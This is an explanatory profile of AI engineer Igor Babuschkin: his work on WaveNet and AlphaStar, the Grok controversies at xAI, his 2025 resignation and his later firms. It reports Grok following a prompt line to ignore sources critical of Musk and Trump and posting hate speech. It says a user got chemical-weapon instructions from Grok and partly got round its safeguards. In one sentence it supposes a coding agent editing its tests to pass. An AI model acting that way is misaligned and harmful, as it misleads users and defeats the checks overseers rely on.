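# Igor Babuschkin's X account (@ibab): xAI, Babuschkin Ventures and River AI

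## Who Igor Babuschkin is and what the account shows

@ibab is the X (formerly Twitter) account of Igor Babuschkin, a machine learning researcher and engineer. He worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and at OpenAI, and co-founded Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in 2023. xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which shares its name with the family of language models behind it. A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and answer questions.

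The turns in Babuschkin's career make the account of interest to people who follow AI safety, the study and practice of preventing serious harm from AI systems. He helped build some of the most capable models of their day, left xAI in August 2025 to start a firm meant to support safety research, and launched another AI company ten months later. Much of the safety field works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Concern about alignment is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

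Babuschkin started in physics and moved into AI after DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo appeared, around 2015 and 2016. He co-authored a DeepMind paper in November 2017, an OpenAI paper in July 2021 and another DeepMind paper in March 2022. In February 2023 Reuters relayed a report that Elon Musk was recruiting Babuschkin, who had "recently left" DeepMind (*Elon Musk recruits team to develop OpenAI's ChatGPT rival*, 2023). Twelve people founded xAI that year. Six of them had left by February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), including Babuschkin, who had started Babuschkin Ventures. He launched River AI in June 2026, and in August Axios (2026) reported that the company had raised $1.1 billion in a round led by General Catalyst and AMP PBC. River AI is still his company as of December 2026.

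### From physics to synthetic speech

Babuschkin worked in particle physics at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. He gives the fullest account of what he did next in General Catalyst's *Own Your AI Experience* (2026), an interview that the investment firm published to mark River AI's funding round. An investor is not going to press hard when interviewing a founder it has just backed, but the research papers confirm the main stages of his career. They also cover his second period at DeepMind, between OpenAI and xAI, which the interview leaves out.

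Babuschkin's early work at DeepMind was on WaveNet, a system that generates speech. *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that produces raw audio one sample at a time, each sample depending on all the samples before it. Babuschkin was not an author, but in the month the paper came out, a GitHub user called ibab published a reimplementation. It had more than 5,400 stars (bookmarks from other users) by late 2024, according to the Ecosyste.ms index. The handle matches the address Babuschkin gave on the follow-up paper a year later.

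Babuschkin was third author of that follow-up, *Parallel WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li and colleagues, 2017), which dealt with speed. A network that has to finish one sample before starting the next makes poor use of chips that do thousands of calculations at once. The researchers therefore used a trained WaveNet to teach a second network that produces its samples in parallel. It generated speech more than 20 times faster than real time with no significant loss of quality, and Google put it into Google Assistant.

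### AlphaStar

Babuschkin later gave AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, as a reason to worry about capable agents. An agent, in today's usage, is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little supervision. (The AlphaStar team used the word more loosely, for any program that observes a situation and acts in it.) *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published in the journal *Nature* in November 2019, describes AlphaStar. Babuschkin was one of 20 people credited with equal contributions and one of six who wrote the paper. Oriol Vinyals and David Silver led the team.

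In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers, gather resources, build an army and try to destroy the other's buildings. Neither can see the whole map. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, and at each step AlphaStar had roughly 10^26 possible choices.

The team first trained a neural network to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. At every step, the network learned to predict what the human did next. This training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. AlphaStar had 139 million of them. The team then fine-tuned the network, or trained it further, on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. Imitation alone produced an agent that ranked above 84% of human players.

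The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a score, and shifts towards what scored well. AlphaStar's basic score was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. With only that score to learn from, a program rarely finds a new strategy that works by chance. Vinyals and colleagues gave the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose, so it learns to stop trying them. To prevent this, the team penalised the agent for straying too far from the human-like play it had started with, and in some games gave it a bonus for following a strategy taken from a human replay. In a simplified test setting, the version with all the human data reached an internal rating of 1,540, compared with 149 for a version without any and 418 for the game's own "very easy" computer opponent.

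An agent that practises against itself can get stuck in a cycle, which DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrated with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock is replaced by one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again, so each version beats the last without the agent improving overall. Playing equally often against every past version breaks the cycle, but it wastes many games on opponents the agent already beats every time.

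The team responded by training the agents in a league. They saved frozen copies of the agents during training to use as opponents, and chose among these opponents by difficulty. Under the default rule, the chance that agent A meets opponent B is proportional to (1 − P)^p, where P is the probability that A beats B and p controls how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. With p at 2, an opponent that A beats half the time is chosen 25 times as often as one that A beats nine times in ten, and an opponent that A always beats is never chosen.

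Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, trained to beat every player in the league. The league also contained three "main exploiters", which trained only against the main agents to find their weaknesses. Once an exploiter was beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or had run out of time, the team froze a copy of it into the league and reset the exploiter to its imitation-stage weights to look for another weakness. Another six "league exploiters" searched for strategies that no player in the league could beat. The main agents then had to learn to counter whatever the exploiters had found. Over 44 days, this process produced almost 900 distinct players.

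The main agents could have become robust, or only good at beating each other. Among the saved players for one race, the team counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only around 200 among main agents alone, so newer main agents mostly beat older ones.

AlphaStar played against people anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. To make the contest fair, it had to move a camera around the map as a human does and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. An earlier version with looser limits had won all ten games of two demonstration series against professionals in December 2018, then lost a further game when it had to use an early form of the camera.

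The Battle.net result is also limited. The final version played 30 games per race, on four maps, against people who did not know they were facing the agent. Vinyals and colleagues noted that this does not measure how the agent would perform against opponents who played it repeatedly and studied it. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the two professionals from the 2018 series, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

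AlphaStar is relevant to arguments about safety because people specified so little of its final play. They chose the score, the human examples and the training scheme, and the strategies emerged from the league. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional player, called the resulting play "unimaginably unusual". But AlphaStar could act only inside a game, and its training kept pulling it back towards human habits, so applying the lesson to agents acting in the wider world needs further argument. In 2019 DeepMind expected the techniques to help make AI systems safer and more robust, while Babuschkin drew a more anxious lesson in his 2025 resignation post.

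### OpenAI, AlphaCode and xAI

Babuschkin was drawn to OpenAI by its "scaling philosophy", broadly the bet that larger models trained with more computing power would keep getting better. He told General Catalyst that he "helped on some large training runs" there, but didn't name them. The firm's introduction to the interview places him in the era of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, though he said it was those models that made the company look promising.

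Babuschkin co-authored two papers from this period. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented Codex, a model that writes computer programs. He is one of the paper's 58 authors, so the credit shows little beyond where he worked. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) has only five authors. It describes small networks trained on tables of simple mathematical operations. A network would memorise its training examples while still doing no better than chance on new ones. If training continued long after it seemed useless, the network could go from chance to perfect accuracy on the new examples.

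The authors called this "grokking". xAI's later chatbot, Grok, takes its name from the same verb but is otherwise unrelated. Researchers have continued to study the effect. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (November 2026) discusses it and cites work that uses it to study how networks do their calculations internally, a line of research that many people in AI safety care about. The effect is also awkward for anyone who trains models, since a test halfway through training may be a poor guide to what the network will be able to do later.

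Earlier, at DeepMind, Babuschkin worked on AlphaCode, a system built to solve programming contest problems. These are harder for a machine than ordinary coding requests because they come as a page of prose, and the solver has to find an algorithm before writing any code. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained a model on 715 gigabytes of public code and then fine-tuned it on contest problems. For each new problem, the model generated a huge number of candidate programs. The system discarded those that failed the sample tests in the problem statement, grouped the rest into clusters, and picked a small set to submit.

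In simulations of ten contests on the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants, AlphaCode finished on average in the top 54.3%, around the middle of the field. In existing collections of problems, 30% to 60% of the programs that passed every test were wrong, and the team built a new collection that reduced this to 4%. Babuschkin is a co-author of the paper, though not one of its thirteen joint first authors. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) describes AlphaCode's successor, *AlphaCode 2*, which was built on Google's Gemini model, as a marked improvement.

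Babuschkin's work at xAI was again engineering. Before models trained specifically to reason had come out, the company's founders bet that language models would become much better at reasoning, and he told General Catalyst that the bet "turned out to be right". His posts began to reach the news while he was at xAI, when he explained Grok's faults in public. Some of those explanations involve the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot before the user types anything. River AI, by contrast, works with open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and change.

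### What the archived posts can show

The public archives of @ibab contain only posts that news sites or aggregators picked up. One archive lists 14 entries, including some repeats. This sample is far too small and selective to show how often Babuschkin writes about safety. Reporters notice an engineer's posts when a product goes wrong or a founder resigns, but are likely to pass over a remark about training methods or a reply to a colleague. A high share of safety posts could therefore reflect the press's interests as easily as his, and he may have posted about subjects that are missing from the archives. The individual posts are still worth reading closely and comparing with what he did later.

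Searches for the name also return Igor Babushkin, the governor of the Russian region of Astrakhan, who has no connection with the account.

The sample includes the explanations of Grok's behaviour, the resignation post, and a prediction from November 2025 that people will soon be unable to recognise text written by AI. The prediction is mainly about how well models will write. Although it has obvious consequences for fraud and propaganda, it would be a stretch to count it as a statement about safety. A post from February 2026, four months before River AI launched, is about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers.

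## Explaining Grok's faults in public, 2023 to 2025

Babuschkin was xAI's head of engineering, and several times when Grok went wrong he answered users on X himself. He usually named a cause, often within a day or two. But he was defending a product his own engineers had built, and people outside xAI mostly could not check his explanations.

### Grok cites OpenAI's rules

Grok went into wide release in December 2023. Within days, the security tester Jax Winterbourne posted a screenshot of it refusing a request, citing "OpenAI's use case policy" (Creative Collaboration, *Elon Musk's new AI bot, Grok, causes stir*, 2023). The Hindu reported that users began to ask whether xAI had trained Grok on OpenAI's codebase.

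Babuschkin replied on 9 December that the web was full of text produced by ChatGPT and that xAI had "accidentally picked up" some of it when training Grok. He called the problem very rare, promised that future versions would not have it, and said xAI had used no OpenAI code.

This account is plausible. If many of the refusals in a model's training data mention OpenAI's policy, the model becomes likely to mention it in its own refusals, whichever company trained it.

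Deliberate copying, however, would leave the same trace. In distillation, developers train one model on the answers of another, which doesn't require the other company's code. Babuschkin's assurance about code therefore didn't rule out distillation, the more serious suspicion. Daily Dot found that many people remained unconvinced, and OpenAI posted a screenshot of Grok's output with the comment "We have a lot in common."

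Musk's testimony in April 2026 made the suspicion harder to dismiss. OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, and he answered "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models*. The exchange didn't specify which models or when, so the 2023 refusal could still have been an accident.

### The Grok 3 benchmark chart

In February 2025 xAI launched Grok 3 with a chart of its scores on AIME 2025, that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which AI companies often use as a benchmark. The chart showed two versions of Grok 3 ahead of o3-mini-high, OpenAI's best available model at the time. OpenAI employees objected that the chart included a figure called cons@64 for Grok 3 but not for o3-mini-high.

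Cons@64 is short for "consensus at 64". The model answers each problem 64 times, and only its most common answer counts. If the right answer is 204, for example, the model might give 204 on 26 tries, 117 on 14, and other numbers on the remaining 24. A single try would have a 41% chance of being right (26 out of 64), but under cons@64 the model gets full credit because 204 came up most often. The method can also lower the score. If the model had answered 117 on 30 tries, it would get no credit for the problem. Usually the score goes up, but the method requires running the model many more times.

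xAI (2025) reported 93.3% for Grok 3 using cons@64, which it described as its highest level of computing effort. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) sets out the other scores.

| Model | One try | cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not on xAI's chart |

On one try each, OpenAI's model beat both versions of Grok.

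Babuschkin insisted that xAI was in the right, and argued that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. According to a TechCrunch report reposted by Kowatek (2025), those charts compared OpenAI's own models with each other. That difference weakens his defence, and xAI's comparison was unfair even if OpenAI was being hypocritical. A company that mixes scoring methods among its own models may exaggerate its progress, but xAI did so to claim a lead over a competitor, while advertising Grok 3 as the "world's smartest AI".

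xAI had at least marked the extra points in a lighter colour. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Grok Grok*, called the chart "more or less cheating" but stopped short of calling it a lie. The researcher Nathan Lambert raised a problem with everybody's charts: none of them showed how much computing power, or money, each model had needed to reach its best score.

Grok 3's ranking no longer matters much. Epoch AI's *Grok 3* page puts the model 138th of 248, down from 6th of 102 at release.

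### The instruction to ignore sources about Musk and Trump

A more serious dispute began soon after the one over the chart. Musk had introduced Grok 3 as a "maximally truth-seeking AI", but users soon found that it would name Donald Trump or Musk when asked who deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure". As a quick fix, xAI added a line to the system prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on the subject, and planned a proper repair once its engineers had found the cause, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Mowshowitz pointed out that users could get round the new line by changing the question slightly.

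Grok was also naming Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. On the weekend of 22 and 23 February, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of a new instruction in the system prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits Walls with the discovery. Other users saw the instruction in Grok's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour once (*Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump*, 2025), but by Sunday morning Grok was mentioning Trump again.

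Babuschkin confirmed the instruction that Sunday. He wrote that an employee had pushed the change thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said it was "obviously not in line with our values" and that xAI had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. He also denied that Musk had been involved "at any point". Fortune reported the denial in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) before xAI's press representatives had answered the magazine's questions, so the denial rested on Babuschkin's word.

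He then wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", a detail that drew more criticism than the rest. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, reproduces the post, dated 23 February. In another reply, he said he wished the employee had talked to him first.

Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review. Javi Soto, an engineer at OpenAI, accused Babuschkin of shifting blame onto an employee. Babuschkin was gentler elsewhere in the discussion, writing that the employee had seen negative posts on X and wanted to help, and that "people make mistakes". He told one critic that they were "over-indexing" on a single employee's change, and that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. In his view, "the system is working as it should".

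### Whether an open prompt is a safeguard

Babuschkin had a point. Outsiders quickly found the instruction, could quote its exact words, and got it removed within about a day. If xAI had hidden the prompt, users would have noticed odd answers and argued over the cause. Mowshowitz, who was harsh about most of the affair, gave xAI "serious props" for admitting the change and for doing little to protect the prompt, since the company could have tried to deny everything.

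However, all of this happened after Grok had already given users answers shaped by the instruction. Users caught it partly because they were already asking about Musk, Trump and misinformation. A subtler instruction on a subject few people were testing could have lasted much longer.

The answer to De Kraker's question is also more awkward than a plain yes, because xAI did have a review. eWeek reported Babuschkin as saying that code reviewers had missed the change, and The Decoder added that it had gone through review before a larger update went live. Both parts of Babuschkin's account can be true if the employee never raised the instruction with anyone and the reviewers overlooked it among other edits. But reviewers should have found the line unusually easy to spot, since it named the company's owner and the president of the United States and instructed a supposedly truth-seeking chatbot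 to disregard evidence about them.

The remark about OpenAI does little to explain this failure. Mowshowitz argued that even if the employee had not absorbed xAI's culture, the company was letting such people push a new system prompt. He also doubted the premise. He suspected, without direct evidence, that the employee had guessed what the boss would want or that leadership had demanded an immediate fix. The first possibility is compatible with Babuschkin's denial, because an employee can try to please Musk without hearing from him. xAI had also just dealt with the death-penalty answers by adding a line to the prompt, and an employee who saw that might well have thought this embarrassing answer called for the same fix.

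Mowshowitz also repeated a hypothetical from the policy analyst Dean Ball, in which someone finds an instruction in OpenAI's prompt not to criticise Joe Biden or the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Few people would then have accepted the explanation that a former Google employee had not yet absorbed OpenAI's culture.

The supposedly open prompt ended with an instruction not to display it. Babuschkin said the instruction was only meant to stop Grok from including the prompt in answers where nobody had asked for it. That is believable, because it didn't stop users from getting the text. But xAI could have told Grok to reveal the prompt only on request, as Mowshowitz suggested. Users were also relying on Grok to reproduce its instructions accurately, which is less reliable than a copy published by xAI.

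A system prompt also doesn't account for everything a chatbot does, since training shapes its answers too. By April 2025, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk or Trump when asked about the biggest spreader of misinformation, and called the question inconclusive. The answer stayed the same across two versions of Grok and several rewordings of the question, which suggested to The Decoder that xAI had changed it on purpose. If xAI did this through training, the change would not appear in the system prompt.

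A potentially more dangerous fault received less attention that February. Linus Ekenstam, a software entrepreneur, said Grok 3 had given him hundreds of pages of instructions for making chemical weapons, including lists of suppliers. He later said that xAI had added safeguards, though users could still get around some of them. Because Grok 3 ran on xAI's own computers, the company could patch it for everyone at once. That makes fixing faults after release more defensible, but a patch can't remove instructions that someone has already copied.

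### The prompt goes wrong again

The same weakness returned in May. Early on the 14th, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X, and the account began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. This time xAI itself explained the fault, saying that an "unauthorized modification" had violated its policies and that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) gave the same account.

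Reviewers had missed a change in February, and someone had bypassed them in May. The Decoder reported that xAI promised extra checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt on their own, and a 24-hour monitoring team. xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. These measures went further than Babuschkin's defence in February because the extra checks were supposed to stop a bad change before users saw it.

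On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic text on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and two days earlier xAI had instructed Grok in its prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

The company blamed different instructions. In a statement on the @grok account, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI said it had traced the problem to three lines by running "ablations", tests in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. The first line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", the second instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third instructed it to reply like a human and be engaging.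 xAI said that together these lines made Grok follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

xAI said the lines were "deprecated instructions", meaning old ones it had meant to stop using, and that a change to the system had brought them back by mistake. A commenter in the forum thread *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions* drew the obvious engineering lesson: if the software that reaches users differs from the software the company tested, the tests mean little.

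Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025), found that the line about political correctness had never appeared in xAI's published prompts, so anyone who checked them would not have seen the prompt Grok was using. Willison blamed xAI's practice of updating the published prompts by hand, and recommended that the company publish each new prompt automatically when it went live. The article also notes that Babuschkin had by then deleted his February post about leaving the prompts unprotected.

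No @ibab post about the July episode has been found, though the archives hold only a small part of what he wrote. He left xAI in August.

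## The resignation post and Babuschkin Ventures

Babuschkin announced on X on 13 August 2025 that he had just finished his last day at xAI. Most of the post is a fond history of the company. His argument about safety takes up a few sentences near the end, just before he introduces Babuschkin Ventures.

### Babuschkin's history of xAI

As a doctoral student at CERN, Babuschkin saw physicists needing ever larger machines to make fewer discoveries, and began to wonder whether superintelligence might be a better way to understand the universe. He asked whether AI could work out a theory of quantum gravity or prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. A proof of the hypothesis was found with AI in November 2026, fifteen months after the post.

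By early 2023 Babuschkin believed a recipe for superintelligence was close. He wrote that he and Musk talked for hours at their first meeting, and that both felt the world needed an AI company with "a different kind of mission". SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk’s xAI, is leaving the company* (2025) quotes the question he linked to the company's founding: "How could we ensure that this technology is used for good?" Musk had been warning about powerful AI for years. The two recruited other engineers who shared their aims.

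Babuschkin presented xAI as a response to the dangers of AI, and his departure as a continuation of the same mission. He didn't explain why he could pursue it better outside the company than as one of its founders.

The most detailed story in the post is about the Memphis supercluster, the computing centre in Tennessee where xAI trains its models. The cluster, also called Colossus, has more than 200,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Babuschkin wrote that industry veterans had told xAI nobody could build the cluster in 120 days, but that the team did.

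Near the end of the 120 days, the machines had trouble communicating. Training a large model is split among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a fault in the connections can hold up the whole run. Musk flew to Memphis, and the infrastructure team followed, landing in the middle of the night. They searched through tens of thousands of lines of hardware listings and traced the problem to a wrong setting in the BIOS, the software that prepares the hardware before the operating system starts. Then the training run worked. Babuschkin remembered it as one of the most exciting nights of his life.

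### The safety argument

Babuschkin came to the subject of safety through a recent dinner with Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Tegmark showed him a photograph of his young sons and asked how people could build AI safely so that "our children can flourish". Babuschkin wrote that the question moved him deeply. Tegmark was one of the leading researchers who called for a pause in AI training soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *A conversation with Max Tegmark inspired AI co-founder Igor Babuschkin shift*.

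Babuschkin didn't take up the call for a pause. His own argument starts from AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning is very powerful when developers scale it up, as AlphaStar showed.
2. Frontier models, the most advanced of their time, are becoming agents that work for longer and on a wider range of tasks.
3. As this happens, they will gain more and more powerful capabilities.
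4. It will therefore be critical to study and advance AI safety.

AlphaStar supports the first premise only for a game, where every match has a clear result. AI companies were already using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, which was better evidence, but Babuschkin didn't cite it.

Babuschkin's forecast of more powerful capabilities has held up well. He had raised proving the Riemann hypothesis as a hope for science, and the proof confirms his forecast about as strongly as a single result could. It doesn't show whether such systems are dangerous, though, and his argument has the same gap. To get from powerful capabilities to an urgent need for safety research, he also needs the premise that more capable agents will do more harm unless people learn how to control them.

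One argument for that premise is that training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, which may differ from what the developers wanted. That difference mattered little in StarCraft, because the team wanted AlphaStar to win and scored it for winning. But if developers score a programming agent on whether its code passes a set of tests, the agent may learn to edit the tests. A more capable agent will find more of these shortcuts, and people will have a harder time spotting them.

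The other concerns the length of the work. Suppose an agent has a one in a thousand chance of making a serious mistake at each step, and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 1% over ten steps (1 − 0.999^10) and about 63% over a thousand. Real agents can notice and undo some of their mistakes, which lowers the figure, but anyone supervising the longer task also has a hundred times as many steps to check.

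Babuschkin made neither argument. Readers who already worry about AI will probably supply the arguments themselves, but the post gives a sceptic little reason to agree.

Even with the gap filled, the conclusion that safety research is critical commits him to very little. People who want AI companies to slow down and people who want them to speed up can both accept it. It doesn't follow that a company should delay a release, publish its test results or accept regulation, or that one kind of research deserves money ahead of another. Babuschkin didn't name a specific failure he wanted to prevent, a research agenda or a policy. He could have said, for example, that he wanted to fund work on what happens inside models, or on whether agents behave differently when being tested.

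He also didn't criticise xAI, although Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" only the month before. The Decoder notes that safety researchers had criticised the company for not publishing model or system cards, which describe how a developer tested a model. Babuschkin had overseen much of xAI's engineering, so few people were better placed to explain what had gone wrong and what might have prevented it. But a farewell post is an odd place for that, and his argument doesn't depend on xAI having done anything wrong.

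### Maniacal urgency

In the post, Babuschkin also praised xAI for working at "ludicrous speed", and wrote that he had learned two lessons from Musk: to dig into technical problems personally, and to have a "maniacal sense of urgency".

This could conflict with safety because many precautions take time, such as testing a model before release, having a second person review a change, and sometimes holding a product back. xAI's record gives some reason for concern, since its reviewers missed the February 2025 change to Grok's system prompt.

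But Babuschkin may see no conflict. A company that builds a data centre quickly doesn't have to release its models quickly, and could spend the time it saved on testing. And anyone who thinks superintelligence is near, as he did, should want safety research done as fast as possible.

Building quickly and doing safety research quickly are both compatible with caution about releases. But Babuschkin was also proud of the releases, and boasted that xAI had shipped frontier models faster than any company in history. Speed and safety would conflict if safety required a slower schedule, and he didn't say whether he would have accepted one.

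The night in Memphis isn't much of a guide to safety work either, because a team in a hurry may be very good at fixing faults that stop its work and still miss ones that don't. The wrong BIOS setting held up the training run, so the engineers knew they had a problem and could work until they solved it. When someone put a bad instruction in Grok's prompt, Grok kept answering questions, and users were the ones who noticed.

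### The two aims of Babuschkin Ventures

Babuschkin said his new firm would support AI safety research and back startups in AI and agentic systems that "advance humanity and unlock the mysteries of our universe". Press coverage tended to merge these two aims. Deccan Chronicle's headline, *Elon Musk's xAI Co-founder Babuschkin Departs To Launch AI Safety Investment Firm*, mentioned only safety, and The Decoder wrote that he planned to back research and startups focused on the safety and ethical challenges of agents. The post is broader, since a startup building an agent to help physicists would fit the second aim without doing any safety work.

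The two aims can require different kinds of funding. A venture capital firm buys shares in young companies and hopes to sell them at a profit. A safety researcher might spend two years showing that a popular way of testing models doesn't work, then publish the result for everyone to use. Such research could be very valuable, but it produces nothing to sell, so it usually needs a grant.

Funding safety research and backing startups can also conflict. Babuschkin argues that safety research becomes critical because agents are getting more capable. If his firm backs startups that make agents more capable, it adds to the problem that its research money is supposed to address. Some startups, such as those that sell tools for monitoring agents, would serve both aims, and profits from others could pay for grants. Babuschkin didn't say how the firm would divide its money.

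### What the firm is known to have done

As of December 2026, no investment or grant in the name of Babuschkin Ventures is publicly known, and there is no confirmed figure for its size or staff. It is also unclear whether the firm still operates. It may have done more than the public record shows, because private investors don't have to announce their deals and small grants to researchers often attract no publicity.

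Babuschkin has made one confirmed investment since leaving xAI, apparently in his own name. On 5 May 2026 RadixArk, a company that makes software for training and running AI models, announced $100 million in seed funding. The venture capital firm Accel led the round, which valued the company at $400 million, including the new money. The announcement lists Babuschkin as an angel investor, an individual who invests in young companies. It doesn't mention Babuschkin Ventures or the size of his investment.

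RadixArk grew out of SGLang, an open-source program that runs trained models efficiently. Its founders, Ying Sheng and Banghua Zhu, had worked at xAI and Nvidia. Babuschkin called SGLang "a crucial part of the infrastructure at xAI" in the announcement.

The RadixArk investment was in AI infrastructure, and nothing in the announcement presents it as a safety project. RadixArk aims to make advanced AI systems much cheaper to build and run, and one of its products, Miles, is for large-scale reinforcement learning. In August 2025 Babuschkin had said safety research would be critical because of how powerful scaled-up reinforcement learning is. Less than nine months later, he was backing a company that helps more people use it. Cheap, open tools arguably help safety too, because researchers outside the big companies need to train and run models on small budgets, but that benefit would be a side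 effect of a product for everyone. The investment was also personal, so it doesn't show whether his firm had money to spend or what it did with it.

By the time of the RadixArk announcement, Babuschkin had started a larger company, River AI, and become its chief executive. It incorporated in Nevada in April 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep their own*, about eight months after he announced the venture firm. He could run both, but River AI has a much clearer public record.

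### Why he left, and the other founders' exits

The only motives Babuschkin gave in the post were Tegmark's question and his wish to continue his mission, but reporters looked for others. The Decoder acknowledged that he hadn't linked his departure to Grok's scandals, but wrote that the timing suggested that "internal tensions and ethical concerns may have played a role". It pointed to Grok's offensive posts and a new feature that let users make nude videos of public figures. SiliconANGLE also recounted the scandals, but noted that he said only good things about xAI. Deccan Chronicle noted that Robert Keele, xAI's head of legal, had left earlier that month.

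The timing is weak evidence because xAI had so many controversies in 2025 that almost any departure would have come soon after one. The warmth of the post is also inconclusive, since a founder who leaves on bad terms may still have good reasons to be polite in public. Musk's reply was also friendly: "We wouldn't be here without you."

The Next Web reported on 28 March 2026 that all eleven of Musk's co-founders, including Babuschkin, had left. The dates below come from that report and from Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*.

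| Co-founder | Left xAI | Reported reason or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | mid-2024 | joined OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | none given |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | started Babuschkin Ventures |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | health |
| Tony Wu | February 2026 | none given |
| Jimmy Ba | February 2026 | tensions over model performance |
| Toby Pohlen, Zihang Dai, Guodong Zhang | by mid-March 2026 | Dai and Zhang later co-founded Epochal |
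| Manuel Kroiss | March 2026 | later co-founded Epochal |
| Ross Nordeen | March 2026 | none given |

In *Elon Musk's xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent*, Wayt dates Szegedy's exit to May 2025 instead. Either way, Babuschkin was the third co-founder to leave, well before the rush of departures in early 2026.

Babuschkin's reason for leaving is the only one in these reports that involves safety. Ba had led research and safety at xAI, but he reportedly left amid tensions over demands to make the models perform better. Nolan found the exact reasons for the departures unclear, and mentioned reports of internal strain over technical demands and the pace of product development. Babuschkin may have felt some of that strain, but he left six months before Wu and Ba, and the reports don't tie him to those disputes.

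Musk played down the departures. In February 2026 he told staff that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In March he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up. This was awkward because Babuschkin had largely overseen that work, and Musk had thanked him for it seven months earlier. But Musk was complaining about xAI's products, above all coding tools that couldn't compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and not that the company had moved too fast to be safe.

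Three other xAI co-founders, Zhang, Dai and Kroiss, also started another AI company. In November 2026 they launched Epochal, which is building AI to forecast events. Zhang put in $100 million of his own money, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026).

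## River AI and the claim that personal AI is aligned AI

Babuschkin launched River AI on 10 June 2026. In the launch letter, the company argues that an AI that truly belongs to one person and works for that person is already aligned. That personal AI is still a research project. River's current product is a service that lets businesses train their own versions of open-weight models.

### Money and customers

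River had raised $1.1 billion by 11 August in two rounds, a seed and a Series A, according to SiliconANGLE's *Personalized AI startup River AI raises $1.1B from consortium backed by Nvidia* (2026). Besides the two lead investors, the backers included the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investor. River disclosed no valuation, Stanciuc reported, so outsiders can't work out how much of the company the investors bought. Nvidia and AMD stand to benefit from River's plan because customers who train their own models need chips.

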